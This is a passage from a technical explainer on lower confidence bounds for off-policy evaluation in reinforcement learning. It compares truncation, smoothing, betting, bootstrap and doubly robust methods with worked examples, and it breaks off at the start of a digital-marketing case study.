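Thomas and colleagues chose the proportions based on preliminary experiments and call the scheme "ad hoc". It can choose c poorly because the small part may contain very few of the large weighted returns that determine the best c. A poor choice loosens the bound but cannot invalidate it, because the large part is not used to choose c.

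### The mountain-car comparison

Thomas and colleagues compared the four bounds on their 100,000 trajectories of mountain car, a standard test problem with an underpowered car. The behaviour policy was mediocre, and the evaluation policy was a version of it adjusted in the direction that improves performance. The average weighted return was 0.191.

| Method | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| Truncation with empirical Bernstein (Theorem 1) | 0.154 |
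| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

The two negative figures imply that b was about 1.5 × 10⁹. The paper's text gives 10^9.4, or about 2.5 × 10⁹, which would put the Hoeffding bound near −9.7 million. Both bounds are useless with either value. Dividing the range by n makes the empirical Bernstein bound 45 times less negative, but 100,000 records are far too few for a range in the billions.

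Anderson's result shows how skewed the data were. With 100,000 records, ε is 0.0043, so the bound counts the largest 430 or so as zeros. That lowers the average from 0.191 to 0.055, so about 70% of the estimate came from fewer than one record in 200, and those records averaged about 32 each.

A moderate threshold works well because it keeps most of the contribution of the large records while limiting the range term. With c = 1, the top 430 records could add at most 0.004 to the average, so the bound could not exceed about 0.06. Thomas and colleagues found that the best threshold was around 100, which holds the range term to 0.009. The bound of 0.154 still depends on having 100,000 trajectories. With 1,000, the range term alone would be about 0.86 for c = 100.

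Theorem 1 also gave clearly higher bounds than the other methods in the website simulation. Both tests used 20-step episodes, so they provide little evidence about much longer ones.

### Replacing the sharp cut-off with a smooth one

Truncation replaces every weighted return above c with c. This creates a kink at c, which complicates gradient-based searches for better policies. Later methods compress large weights gradually instead.

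Metelli, Russo and Restelli (2021), in *Subgaussian and Differentiable Importance Sampling for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, first prove that the plain importance-weighted average can be very unreliable. Let m be the expected squared weight. They construct cases where, with probability at least delta, the error is of the order of √(m/(delta × n)). Lowering delta from 0.05 to 0.001 multiplies this error by about seven, but multiplies a penalty proportional to √ln(1/delta) by only about 1.5. The Hoeffding penalty is such a penalty, but it is also proportional to b, which can be far larger than √m.

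Their remedy replaces each weight w with

w / (1 − λ + λw)

for some λ between 0 and 1. The result is a compromise between w and 1 that never exceeds 1/λ. With the best λ, the error is at most (2 + √3) × √(2m ln(1/delta)/(3n)) with probability at least 1 − delta, for returns between 0 and 1. The logarithm is back, and the formula contains no b.

This result is hard to use in a safety test. The best λ depends on m, which the analyst often does not know. Metelli and colleagues offer a way to choose λ from the data, but their guarantee requires a minimum n that depends on the expected cube of the weight. The constants are also large. If the evaluation policy in the worked example always chooses the same one of the five actions, m is 5 and the penalty with 2,000 records is 0.264, nearly twice Hoeffding's.

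The method also does not remove the difficulty with long episodes. In the two-action problem, m is 3.25 for one step and about 130,000 for ten. A follow-up, *Minimax off-policy evaluation and learning with subgaussian and differentiable importance weighting* (Metelli, Russo and Restelli, 2025), suggests that better estimators cannot do much about this. It proves a limit on how accurate any off-policy estimator can be in the worst case, and presents an estimator whose error, under certain conditions, shrinks at the rate this limit allows.

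### Logarithmic smoothing

Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, give a bound that an analyst can compute without knowing b, m or the variance. For any positive λ chosen without looking at the records, it holds with probability at least 1 − delta that

V ≥ (1/(λn)) × Σ ln(1 + λX_i) − ln(1/delta)/(λn)

ln(1 + λX_i)/λ is close to X_i when X_i is small and grows very slowly when X_i is large. The table compares the three treatments for a record whose return is 1, with c = 100 and λ = 0.01.

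| Importance weight | Truncation | Metelli and colleagues' weight | Logarithmic smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.252 | 0.2497 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.88 | 3.92 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 69 |
| 316 | 100 | 76 | 143 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 100 | 921 |

Truncation and logarithmic smoothing never raise a value, so each errs on the cautious side. Metelli and colleagues' formula slightly raises weights below 1.

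The guarantee follows from Markov's inequality, as Hoeffding's does, but the proof is shorter. The expected value of 1 + λX_i is 1 + λV. Because the records are independent, the product of all n factors has the expected value (1 + λV)ⁿ. By Markov's inequality, the product reaches (1 + λV)ⁿ/delta with probability at most delta. Otherwise, taking logarithms gives

Σ ln(1 + λX_i) < n ln(1 + λV) + ln(1/delta)

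Since ln(1 + λV) is at most λV, rearranging gives the bound. Skipping this simplification gives a slightly higher bound, (exp(λB) − 1)/λ, where B is the simpler bound. The proof uses only independence and the fact that weighted returns are never negative. If some actions lack support, the expected factor is below 1 + λV and the proof still holds.

Sakhi and colleagues state their result for one-step problems and leave general reinforcement learning to future work. The derivation above also applies to a whole trajectory treated as one record, but the bound can still be very loose for long episodes.

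The logarithmic smoothing bound depends heavily on λ. In the two-action problem, where V is 0.45, a typical log of 100 records gives a Hoeffding bound of 0.205 and an empirical Bernstein bound of only 0.065. The higher form of logarithmic smoothing gives 0.285 with λ = 0.5, but 0.116 with λ = 0.1, which is the 1/√n setting that Sakhi and colleagues use in their evaluation experiments. With 2,000 records, the 1/√n setting gives 0.376, still below Hoeffding's 0.395. When b is as small as 2, it is hard to improve on the Hoeffding bound without tuning.

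The default did better in their own tests. They turned a public classification dataset into a one-step problem where the action is choosing a label and the correct label usually earns a reward. The table shows how far each bound fell below the true value. Implicit exploration, an earlier method, adds a small constant to the behaviour policy's probability before dividing by it.

| Records | Empirical Bernstein with truncated weights | Implicit exploration | Logarithmic smoothing |
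|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 92% | 37% | 36% |
| 2,048 | 44% | 17% | 16% |
| 16,384 | 14% | 4.1% | 3.5% |

Across about 500 further combinations of datasets and policies, logarithmic smoothing again gave the tightest bound. Sakhi and colleagues prove that its bound is always tighter than that of implicit exploration for the same λ, but the difference can be small. In the table, implicit exploration already achieves most of the improvement over the empirical Bernstein bound.

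Their theory also shows that, if a bound uses only the averages of the X_i and of their squares, truncating the weighted return at 1/λ is the best method in the family they study. Many practitioners truncate the weight alone, which is equally good only when every return is 0 or 1. Thomas and colleagues had already truncated the weighted return.

*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) studies another way to reduce large weights, exponential smoothing, which raises the behaviour policy's probability to a power between 0 and 1 before dividing by it. For policies learned from the log, Sakhi and colleagues use a variant of logarithmic smoothing to prove a tighter guarantee than earlier work had given for exponential smoothing.

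### Removing the need to choose λ

*Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) identifies weaknesses in logarithmic smoothing's guarantee for learned policies. The guarantee covers a single batch of data, so a company cannot use it to retrain on all its past data when a new batch arrives. It also contains a variance-like term that stays above zero even if the behaviour policy is already the best one.

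In *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds*, Ryu, Kwon and colleagues (2025) make the related criticism that the accuracy Sakhi and colleagues prove depends on the average square of the weighted returns, not on their variance. If every weighted return were 0.9, the variance would be zero but the average square would be 0.81. The best λ also depends on quantities the analyst does not know.

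Ryu and colleagues solve both problems with an argument about betting. Suppose an analyst wants to test whether V could be as low as some value v. A gambler starts with one unit of money and stakes a fixed share f of it on each record. The staked part grows or shrinks by the factor X_i/v, and the rest stays as cash. After n records, the gambler has

(1 − f + f × X₁/v) × … × (1 − f + f × X_n/v)

If v is the true value, each factor has an expected value of 1, so the gambler expects to break even. By Markov's inequality, the gambler's final wealth reaches 1/delta with probability at most delta. Final wealth above 1/delta is strong evidence that v is too low, so the lower bound is the smallest v for which the final wealth does not exceed 1/delta. Setting f = λv/(1 + λv) reproduces the higher form of logarithmic smoothing exactly, so choosing λ amounts to choosing a stake.

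Ryu and colleagues use a strategy that Cover devised in 1991 for investing in shares. They divide the starting money among all stakes between 0 and 1 instead of picking one. The final total is at least 1/√(π(n + 1)) times what the best single stake, chosen in hindsight, would have produced. The analyst can therefore search for the best stake on the same records, without splitting the data, as long as they replace 1/delta with √(π(n + 1))/delta. In the two-action problem with 100 records, this method needs no tuning and gives a bound of about 0.234, compared with 0.285 from a well-chosen λ and 0.205 from Hoeffding.

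Ryu and colleagues tested the method by using it to choose among 48 policies, taking the one with the highest lower bound. They used three datasets, each at three sizes, and repeated each test 50 times. In all nine settings, the betting bound's choices were the best on average or within statistical error of the best. On the smallest version of one dataset, its choices improved on a baseline by 44%, compared with 41% for the empirical Bernstein bound and 35% for logarithmic smoothing. The differences mostly shrank as the data grew. The tests did not measure how close each bound came to the true value.

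## Methods that need less data and what they give up

In the worked example, the Hoeffding bound needs about 1,300 records to reach the required 0.45, the empirical Bernstein bound needs about 725, and Student's t-test needs about 115. The t-test needs fewer records because it relies on an assumption about the data that may be false. If it is false, the error rate can exceed delta. Several other methods also need less data but give a weaker guarantee.

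### Weighted importance sampling

Ordinary importance sampling divides the sum of the weighted returns by n. Weighted importance sampling, also known as self-normalised importance sampling, divides it by the sum of the weights:

V_WIS = (w₁G₁ + … + w_nG_n) / (w₁ + … + w_n)

The result is a weighted average of the logged returns, so it always lies between 0 and 1. The table shows both estimators applied to ten records from the two-action problem, where the true value is 0.45.

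| Records showing action A | Ordinary estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 1.03 | 0.49 |

The weighted estimator has a standard deviation of about 0.065, compared with 0.245 for the ordinary one. *Large Language Bayes* (2025) gives the standard formula for large logs, in which n times the weighted estimator's variance approaches E[w²(G − V)²]. For the ordinary estimator, n times the variance is E[w²G²] − V². The weighted estimator therefore does well when the heavily weighted returns are close to V. Here the values are 0.01 for the weighted estimator and 0.60 for the ordinary one. The advantage can reverse, though. If action A returned 0 and action B returned 1, the values would be 0.16 for the weighted estimator and 0.01 for the ordinary one.

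The drawback of weighted importance sampling is its bias. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017) explain in *Bootstrapping with Models* that with a single record the weight cancels, so the result is an unbiased estimate of the behaviour policy's value. As the log grows, the estimate moves towards the evaluation policy's value. In the two-action problem, its expected value is 0.30 with one record and about 0.425 with ten.

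This bias pulls the estimate towards the old policy's value, so it lowers the estimate when the new policy is better than the old one and raises it when the new policy is worse. Hanna and colleagues consider the bias harmless if the only question is whether the new policy beats the old one, since the pull does not lift the estimate above the old policy's value. It matters more when the required level is below that value.

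Weighted importance sampling also loses the protection against missing support. Suppose that in 30% of episodes the evaluation policy takes an action the behaviour policy never tries. It earns 0 in those episodes and 0.8 in the rest, so its true value is 0.56. The ordinary estimate converges to this value, but the weighted estimate converges to 0.8.

### Why Hoeffding's inequality does not apply

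Setting b to 1 in the Hoeffding bound is not valid for the weighted estimate, even though that estimate always lies between 0 and 1. Each term of the estimate is w_iG_i divided by the sum of all the weights, so changing one record changes every term. The terms are therefore dependent, but the derivation of the bound requires independence to replace the expected value of a product with a product of expected values. The derivation also limits the distance between an estimate and its own expected value, and the expected value of the weighted estimate is not V.

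Subtracting a Hoeffding penalty with b = 1 from the weighted estimate can give a lower bound far above the true value. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses action A with probability 0.001 and otherwise chooses B, while the evaluation policy chooses each half the time. A returns 0 and B returns 1, so the evaluation policy's value V is 0.5. About 61% of logs with 500 records contain no A. For those logs, the weighted estimate is exactly 1, and subtracting the penalty gives a supposed 95% lower bound of 0.945.

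The average weight in such a log is about 0.5 instead of 1, which clearly indicates a problem. The effective sample size, a popular diagnostic, would not reveal it. This is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, and it estimates how many records from the evaluation policy would be equally informative. All 500 weights are equal here, so the effective sample size is 500, the highest possible value.

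When episodes are long, every weight in the log may be zero, which leaves the weighted estimate undefined. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) tests both estimators on a problem where the true value is either 1/4 or 3/4 and only rare episodes carry information about which. When the log contains no such episodes, the test sets the weighted estimate to 1/2, which is off by 1/4 in either case.

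### A valid bound for the weighted estimate

Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, derive a valid bound differently, by measuring how far the estimate could move if a fresh record replaced one of the logged ones. Returns lie between 0 and 1, so the change is at most the old record's share of the total weight plus the new record's share. The estimate is therefore stable when no record has a large share.

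Computing this needs no knowledge of the rewards. The analyst keeps the logged situations, redraws the actions from the behaviour policy many times on a computer, and recalculates the weights. For delta up to about 0.27, the bound is

L = B × (V_WIS − ε) − √(ln(2/delta)/(2n))

where a negative result, inside the brackets or overall, counts as zero. The three parts deal with three sources of error:

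- The margin ε covers the instability of the estimate. It equals √(2(S + U) × (ln(2/delta) + ½ ln(1 + S/U))), where S adds up the expected squares of the combined weight shares and U is the average of S over redrawn actions.
- The factor B, which is at most 1, corrects for bias. To find it, the analyst removes whichever record leaves the smallest total weight, divides n by that total, averages over redrawn actions and takes the reciprocal.
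- The last term allows for the chance that the logged situations were unusually favourable. It is a Hoeffding penalty with a range of 1, valid here because the policy's values in separate situations are independent.

The result covers only one-step problems. The records must be independent, and the analyst must know the behaviour policy's probability for every action in each logged situation, not just the action it took. The theorem also requires that exactly one action in each situation earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, as when the task is to pick the correct label.

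Kuzborskij and colleagues added this last condition after finding a mistake in their original proof. They had used an inequality that requires the sum of the weighted rewards to rise with the weights, which may not happen because the rewards also depend on the actions that produced those weights. It is still unknown whether the original step is true. The corrected theorem does not apply when, for example, a clinic scores recovery on a scale.

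The main test of the new bound used a synthetic problem with 10,000 records and an effective sample size of 655. The bound stayed below the true value in all 100 repetitions and was considerably tighter than three competing finite-sample bounds at delta up to 0.1. A bound based on empirical likelihood, whose guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite data, came much closer to the true value on average but exceeded it too often when delta was small.

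They also used the bounds to choose among three policies. With 5,000 synthetic records, the new bound selected policies with an average reward of 1.000, compared with 0.710 for an empirical Bernstein bound on smoothed weights. On eight real datasets, its choices averaged 0.90 or 0.91, although the competing finite-sample bounds often matched it on the larger datasets. On two datasets, every bound was useless at delta = 0.01, so they raised delta to 0.05. Raising delta is reasonable when comparing methods, but not in a safety test, where the user must fix delta beforehand.

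The bound can still be loose. If the two policies are identical, every weight is 1. With 10,000 records and delta at 0.05, the theorem's formula then subtracts about 0.09, compared with 0.012 for Hoeffding. The new bound is therefore most useful when b is large but no single record dominates the total weight.

### The t-test

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, compare the truncation bound with two approximate methods that work on ordinary weighted returns. The simpler one is Student's t-test:

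L = average − t × s/√n

Here s is the sample standard deviation and t is a tabulated number, about 1.65 for large logs at delta = 0.05. In the worked example with 2,000 records and a sample variance of 1.2, the penalty is 0.040, compared with 0.088 for empirical Bernstein and 0.137 for Hoeffding.

The lower bound based on the normal approximation does not include the range of the weighted returns. It assumes that their average follows a normal distribution, which becomes approximately true as the sample size n grows. The formula does not show whether n is large enough, so the user has no guarantee at any particular sample size.

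The t-test's error depends on the direction of the skew. When weighted returns have a long upper tail, most logs give low averages and the rest have a large sample standard deviation s, so the t-test's lower bound tends to be conservative. Rare bad outcomes tend to make the bound too high. Suppose all weights are 1 and a treatment returns 1 in 99% of cases and 0 in the rest. About 60% of logs with 50 records contain no failure. In those logs, s is zero and the t-test's lower bound is 1, although the true value is 0.99. If the clinic requires a value of at least 0.995, it approves a policy that should fail. The Hoeffding bound for the same logs is 0.83.

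### The bias-corrected bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates the distribution of the average from the log itself instead of assuming that it is normal. A basic version works as follows:

1. Draw n records at random from the log, putting each one back before drawing the next.
2. Compute the average of the drawn records.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times and sort the averages.
4. For delta = 0.05, take the 100th smallest as the lower bound.

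Thomas and colleagues use a refinement called BCa ("bias corrected and accelerated"), which uses a different position in the sorted list. One adjustment depends on how many resampled averages fall below the original average. The other depends on skew, which is estimated from how the average changes when each record is left out in turn.

The test of the error rates used samples from a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 50, which has a long upper tail and a mean of 100. It computed 95% lower bounds from 20 to 2,000 samples over 100,000 trials.

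| Method | How often the bound exceeded the true mean |
|---|---|
| Truncation with empirical Bernstein | Never |
| t-test | Well below 5% for small samples, approaching 5% as they grew |
| BCa bootstrap | Around 5% at every sample size |

The bootstrap's error rate was thus just below the limit the user had accepted, which is why its bounds are tight. But this gamma distribution is only mildly skewed. Its skewness, a standard measure of asymmetry, is 1.4, close to the 1.5 for weighted returns in the one-step two-action problem. The mountain-car data were far more skewed, with a largest value more than a thousand times the mean. The simulation therefore supports using the bootstrap for short episodes but gives little evidence about long ones.

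Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that use either method "semi-safe", meaning that they would be safe if a reasonable but false assumption were true. They argue that this assumption may matter less than every method's assumption that the environment stays the same, and they note that medical researchers routinely use BCa. However, a second false assumption can add to the harm done by the first.

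*Position* (2024), a paper on benchmarks in reinforcement learning, notes that bootstrap intervals are often the narrowest available but tend to be too narrow for their stated confidence level. Hanna and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that bootstrapping the ordinary estimate gave overconfident bounds unless they first rescaled the returns to lie between 0 and 1. A resample can contain only outcomes already in the log, so the bootstrap cannot account for a type of failure that the log lacks. In the treatment example, every resample of a log with no failures averages exactly 1.

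Simulation is the best way to look for such errors. The analyst builds a simulator that resembles the real problem, generates many logs, and counts how often the bound computed from a log exceeds the known true value. A small number of logs gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. With 100 logs and a true error rate of 5%, the observed rate will often be anywhere from 1% to 9%.

### Bootstrapping with a learned model

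Hanna and colleagues combine the bootstrap with a model of the environment. From each resampled log, they estimate how likely each next state is after each action. They simulate the evaluation policy in this model and record its average return. The lower bound is again a low percentile of these averages.

A model-based method needs no importance weights, which can become enormous in long episodes. It also works when nobody knows the behaviour policy's probabilities, as in a clinic where doctors decided by judgement. But the bound depends on the model being right. If the log has little data on some action, the model has to rely on an assumption. If the environment is too complex for the chosen type of model to represent, more data will not remove the resulting error.

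The method was tested on a 100-step version of mountain car and on CliffWorld, where a moving point must reach a goal without falling off cliffs. It generally gave tighter bounds from fewer trajectories than bootstraps based on importance sampling alone, with error rates near or below 5%, except when a log held only two trajectories. In mountain car, untried actions were assumed to leave the car where it was, which made the estimates cautious.

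In CliffWorld they also tried a model that could not represent the true motion. The bound settled at a value that was too low, which is harmless, but another wrong model could have made it too high. They derived a limit on the model's error, but it grows with the largest possible return and is too loose to subtract from the bound. They recommend testing the model on trajectories held back from training, and weighting its errors by the importance weights so that situations the new policy would often encounter count for more. This check requires the behaviour policy's probabilities, so the clinic could not use it.

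Later work supplied some of the missing theory. *Model-based Bootstrap of Controlled Markov Chains* (Su, Banerjee and Klabjan, 2026) proves that a related method gives correct intervals in the limit of infinite data, even if the behaviour policy was unknown and changed over time. On the RiverSwim test problem, its 95% intervals contained the true value about 92% to 97% of the time when data were plentiful. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a method that can also use fragments of trajectories. Both results apply to problems with a limited number of distinct states, and neither bounds the error rate for a log of a given size.

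### Doubly robust estimation

A model can also reduce the variance of importance sampling without replacing it. In a one-step problem, the doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses the logged return to correct it:

D_i = predicted value of the evaluation policy + w_i × (G_i − predicted return of the logged action)

Suppose a model of the two-action problem predicts returns of 0.45 for A and 0.30 for B, when the true returns are 0.50 and 0.25. The predicted value of the evaluation policy is 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.42. A record of A gives an estimate of 0.42 + 4 × 0.05 = 0.62, and a record of B gives 0.42 − 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.4075. The expected estimate is 0.2 × 0.62 + 0.8 × 0.4075 = 0.45, which is the true value even though both predictions were wrong. The standard deviation of the estimate from a single record falls from 0.775 without the model to 0.085 with it.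 A very poor model would still leave the estimate unbiased, but could increase its variance.

Jiang and Li extended this estimator from one-step problems to whole trajectories, working backwards from the last step. At each step, they add the logged reward to the corrected estimate for the later steps, subtract the model's prediction for the logged action, multiply the result by that step's probability ratio, and add the model's value for the current state. The model has to come from separate data. To avoid wasting records, they split the log in two, use each half to correct a model built from the other, and average the results.

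In the mountain car problem with 5,000 trajectories, the doubly robust estimate had a smaller error than ordinary or weighted importance sampling for all four evaluation policies. In a sailing problem, weighted importance sampling matched the doubly robust estimate for two of the four. A variant of the doubly robust estimate that relies on the model's predictions of the next state was the most accurate on simulated fundraising emails with 22 steps, where those predictions were almost perfect.

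Doubly robust estimation does not solve the problem of long episodes. It removes the variance from the behaviour policy's choice of actions, but not the variance from random rewards and state changes, which the squared weights still multiply. Jiang and Li prove that, without further knowledge of the environment, no unbiased estimator can have lower variance than their doubly robust estimator with perfect predictions.

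### Strict and approximate intervals for the doubly robust estimate

Hoeffding's inequality applies to the doubly robust estimate because the corrected trajectories are independent once the model is fixed. However, the range must cover the worst combination of rewards, predictions and weights, so a good model reduces the variance without necessarily reducing the range. In the two-action problem, if the analyst knows only that returns lie between 0 and 1, the range is 4 with or without the model. With 100 records, the model reduces a typical t-test penalty from 0.13 to 0.014 but leaves the Hoeffding penalty at 0.49. This helps explain why Jiang and Li prefer normal approximations, because a strict Hoeffding interval would hide most of their improvement. They subtract a chosen multiple of the standard error, a rule they also use in their policy-improvement experiments.

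*SNPL* (2025), which bounds several measures of a policy's performance at once, also combines doubly robust estimates with a normal approximation. As with the t-test, the guarantee then holds only as the amount of data grows without bound. If a few corrected trajectories dominate the standard error, the log may be too small.

An analyst can keep a strict guarantee and still gain from a prediction by using the empirical Bernstein bound, which gets tighter as variance falls. Even predicting a constant 0.4 for both actions reduces the standard deviation in the two-action problem from 0.775 to 0.175. With 2,000 records and a range of 4, the penalty falls from about 0.064 to 0.028. A constant prediction helps because the expected weight is known to be 1. *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification* (2026) recommends using this fact directly, for example in betting bounds.

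The correction gives up two protections. Corrected values can be far below zero, so the truncation theorem, which requires nonnegative values, no longer applies. Missing support can also make the bound too high, because the data never correct the model's prediction for an untried action. If the model predicts 0.8 for an untried action that actually earns 0.1, and the evaluation policy takes that action in 30% of episodes, the estimate is 0.21 too high on average.

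Hanna and colleagues bootstrap a version that also divides by the sum of the weights. It performed about as well as their model-based method in mountain car, and a wrong model does not prevent it from converging to the true value. With small logs, though, dividing by the sum of the weights biases it towards the behaviour policy's value.

### Choosing a method

Whether an approximate bound is acceptable should depend on how serious a wrong approval would be. Hanna and colleagues recommend exact methods when safety must be strictly guaranteed and there is enough data. The sample sizes below are rough guides based on the examples and experiments above. The analyst should choose the method before seeing the returns.

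| Cost of a wrong approval | Data and episodes | Suitable method | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | One or a few steps, hundreds to thousands of records | Hoeffding if b is small, otherwise empirical Bernstein or betting | That b is provable, where the bound uses it |
| Serious harm | Around 20 steps, 100,000 records or more | Truncation with empirical Bernstein | That the threshold came from separate records |
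| Serious harm | Long episodes or few records | None of these, unless the new policy stays close to the old one | Whether a small supervised trial is possible |
| Limited and reversible | One step, one correct action, thousands of records | Self-normalised bound | Average weight and largest weight share |
| Limited and reversible | A few steps, around 100 records or more | t-test or BCa bootstrap | Error rate in simulation, and whether rare failures could be missing |
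| Limited and reversible | Longer episodes, model of uncertain quality | Weighted doubly robust bootstrap | Support, and the pull towards the old policy |
| Limited and reversible | Unknown behaviour policy, or an evaluation policy that never randomises | Model-based bootstrap | Prediction errors on held-back trajectories |

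## How the penalty changes when sound data is added

A good policy can fail the safety test just because the log is too small. If the added records are genuine and correctly logged, more data from the same behaviour policy shrinks the penalty at a rate the analyst can calculate in advance. Records from a different policy can increase the penalty unless the analyst weights them properly. The ordinary guarantee no longer holds if the analyst recomputes the bound whenever new data arrives.

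### The square-root rate

The Hoeffding penalty is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as much. In the worked example, the penalty is 0.137 with 2,000 records, 0.068 with 8,000 and 0.034 with 32,000.

Adding one record multiplies the penalty by √(n/(n + 1)), which cuts it by a fraction of about 1/(2n). With 2,000 records, the cut is 0.025%, or about 0.00003. A new weighted return of 0 lowers the average by 0.0003, about nine times the reduction in the penalty, and a weighted return of 5 raises it by 0.0022. The bound rises only if the new weighted return is above the average minus half the penalty, a threshold of about 0.55 here, so the bound can fall as records are added even though the penalty steadily shrinks.

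To plan a sample size, set the penalty equal to the margin, which is the expected average minus the required level, and solve for n:

n = b² × ln(1/delta) / (2 × margin²)

In the worked example the margin is 0.62 − 0.45 = 0.17, so n = 25 × 2.996 / (2 × 0.0289), or 1,296 records. The table lists the number of records for other margins and ranges at delta = 0.05.

| Margin | b = 1 | b = 5 | b = 20 |
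|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 52 | 1,296 | 20,732 |
| 0.10 | 150 | 3,745 | 59,915 |
| 0.05 | 600 | 14,979 | 239,659 |
| 0.01 | 14,979 | 374,467 | 5,991,465 |

With a log of exactly this size, the policy passes only if the average weighted return is at least as high as expected, which happens about half the time. More data raises that chance. If the variance of the weighted returns is 1.2, about 1,960 records give the policy in the worked example a 90% chance of passing.

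### Predicting the bound for a larger log

Planning with the Hoeffding bound requires an estimate of the average, and bounds that use the sample variance also require an estimate of the variance. A small log can supply both. Thomas and colleagues use this approach in their work on policy improvement because they want to propose only policies that are likely to pass a later safety test.

The method uses n records to predict the truncation bound for a planned log of m records. It chooses the threshold c using one twentieth of the records, as before, but now picks the c that looks best for a log of size m. A larger planned log allows a higher threshold because it makes the range term smaller. The method then puts the average and variance of the truncated returns in the remaining records into the formula for the bound, with m in place of the actual number of records. The t-test version divides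 the sample standard deviation by √m instead of √n, and the bootstrap version draws m records for each resample instead of n.

Suppose a pilot log of 500 records has an average of 0.62 and a sample variance of 1.2, with b = 5. The empirical Bernstein bound for the pilot is 0.401, which fails the test. The predicted bound for 2,000 records is 0.532, so more data looks worthwhile.

The truncation result is a guaranteed lower bound only when m equals the number of records already collected. Otherwise it is an estimate, and possibly a poor one. The average of the pilot log has a standard error of about 0.049, so the prediction of 0.532 could easily be 0.1 too high or too low. The prediction will be too low if the pilot contains none of the rare, very large weighted returns.

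If the pilot's results determine how many further records to collect, the analyst should leave the pilot out of the final bound. Otherwise, the total sample size would depend on the data, and the Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein bounds both assume that it does not.

### Adding records with a different range

Companies often change their policies, so a growing log usually contains records from several policies. Each policy has its own range, because an action that was rare under one policy may have been common under another.

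The derivation of the Hoeffding bound needs only a small change. If record i has range b_i, Hoeffding's lemma limits its factor to exp(λ²b_i²/8). The product of all n factors then gives

Pr(average − V ≥ t) ≤ exp(λ² × Σb_i²/8 − λnt)

The best choice of λ is now 4nt/Σb_i², which turns the right side into exp(−2n²t²/Σb_i²). Setting this equal to delta gives

penalty = √(ln(1/delta) × Σb_i² / (2n²))

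If all the ranges equal b, the sum is nb² and the formula reduces to the usual one.

Now suppose a log has n records with range b, and the company adds m records with range b'. The penalty falls only if

(nb² + mb'²)/(n + m)² < b²/n

Multiplying out and cancelling the common terms leaves a simple condition:

b'² < b² × (2 + m/n)

A small batch of new records therefore helps only if its range is less than about 1.4 times the old one. In the worked example, suppose the company adds 500 records with a range of 20 to the existing 2,000. The new range b' would have to be below 7.5 for the penalty to fall, so the penalty instead rises from 0.137 to 0.245. If the average stays at 0.62, the lower bound falls from 0.483 to 0.375, and the policy now fails the test because the company added genuine data. The company would have to add more than 28,000 such records to bring the penalty below its original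 value.

*Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (Agarwal, Basu and colleagues, 2017) shows the same effect in the variance of the estimate. In its example, one behaviour policy resembles the evaluation policy and another usually does the opposite. With one record from each, the plain average has a variance of 64.27. Throwing away the record from the dissimilar policy reduces it to 4.27.

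### Weighting the records

Discarding data is a crude remedy. The plain average gives every record the same say, however wide its range, and the analyst can change that. Let a_i be the share of record i in a weighted average, with all shares adding up to 1. The weighted average still has the expected value V, and its penalty is

√(ln(1/delta) × Σa_i²b_i² / 2)

This is smallest when each share is proportional to 1/b_i², and the penalty is then

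√(ln(1/delta) / (2 × Σ(1/b_i²)))

Each record adds 1/b_i² to a sum, and the penalty falls as that sum grows, so more data can never increase this penalty. In the example, the 2,000 original records contribute 2,000/25 = 80 and the 500 new ones contribute 500/400 = 1.25. The new records now lower the penalty slightly, from 0.137 to 0.136, instead of raising it.

Collecting data with the evaluation policy itself, where that is safe, can also reduce the penalty substantially. Every importance weight is then 1, so the range is 1, and one such record contributes as much to the formula as 25 records with a range of 5. Adding 500 such records lowers the penalty to 0.051. If all 3,000 records had equal shares instead, the penalty would be 0.204.

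The shares must come from the ranges, which are known in advance, not from the returns in the log. Thomas and colleagues use slightly different shares in their truncation theorem, proportional to 1/c_i, where c_i is the truncation threshold. If the ranges replaced the thresholds, these shares would give a Hoeffding penalty of 0.144 for the 2,500 records in the example, which is far better than 0.245 but slightly worse than leaving the new records out.

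Another approach, the balanced estimator of Agarwal and colleagues, changes the importance weights. It divides the evaluation policy's probability of the logged action by the average probability of that action across all the behaviour policies, counting each policy in proportion to its number of records. An action that was rare under one policy but common under another then no longer gets a huge weight. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the estimator's variance is never higher than that of the plain average, provided each behaviour policy can take every action that matters. The estimator is unbiased as long as at least one of the policies can take each such action.

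The balanced estimator does not always make the best use of the data. In the two-record example, the formulas give it a variance of about 12.4, which is much better than 64.27 but still worse than discarding one record. Weighting each record by the inverse of its variance gives 4.20, and is the only one of these methods that improves on discarding a record. But the analyst rarely knows the variances. *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies* (2020) notes that these ideal weights have to be estimated from the data, and that whether they do better than the balanced estimator depends on the problem. The loss of accuracy from estimating them disappears as the log grows, but may still matter for a log of fixed size. Work on better weightings continues, for example in *Variational Approach to Optimal IPS Estimator for Multi-logger Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026). For a strict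 lower bound, weighting by 1/b_i² has the advantage of needing only the ranges.

### The digital-marketing study

The website study by Thomas and colleagues shows how a bound improves in a setting where real decisions depend on it. In their simulator, visitors clicked on about 0.4% of the advertisements shown, so most trajectories had a return of zero. The true values were 0.0765 clicks per visitor for the behaviour policy and 0.086 for the evaluation policy.

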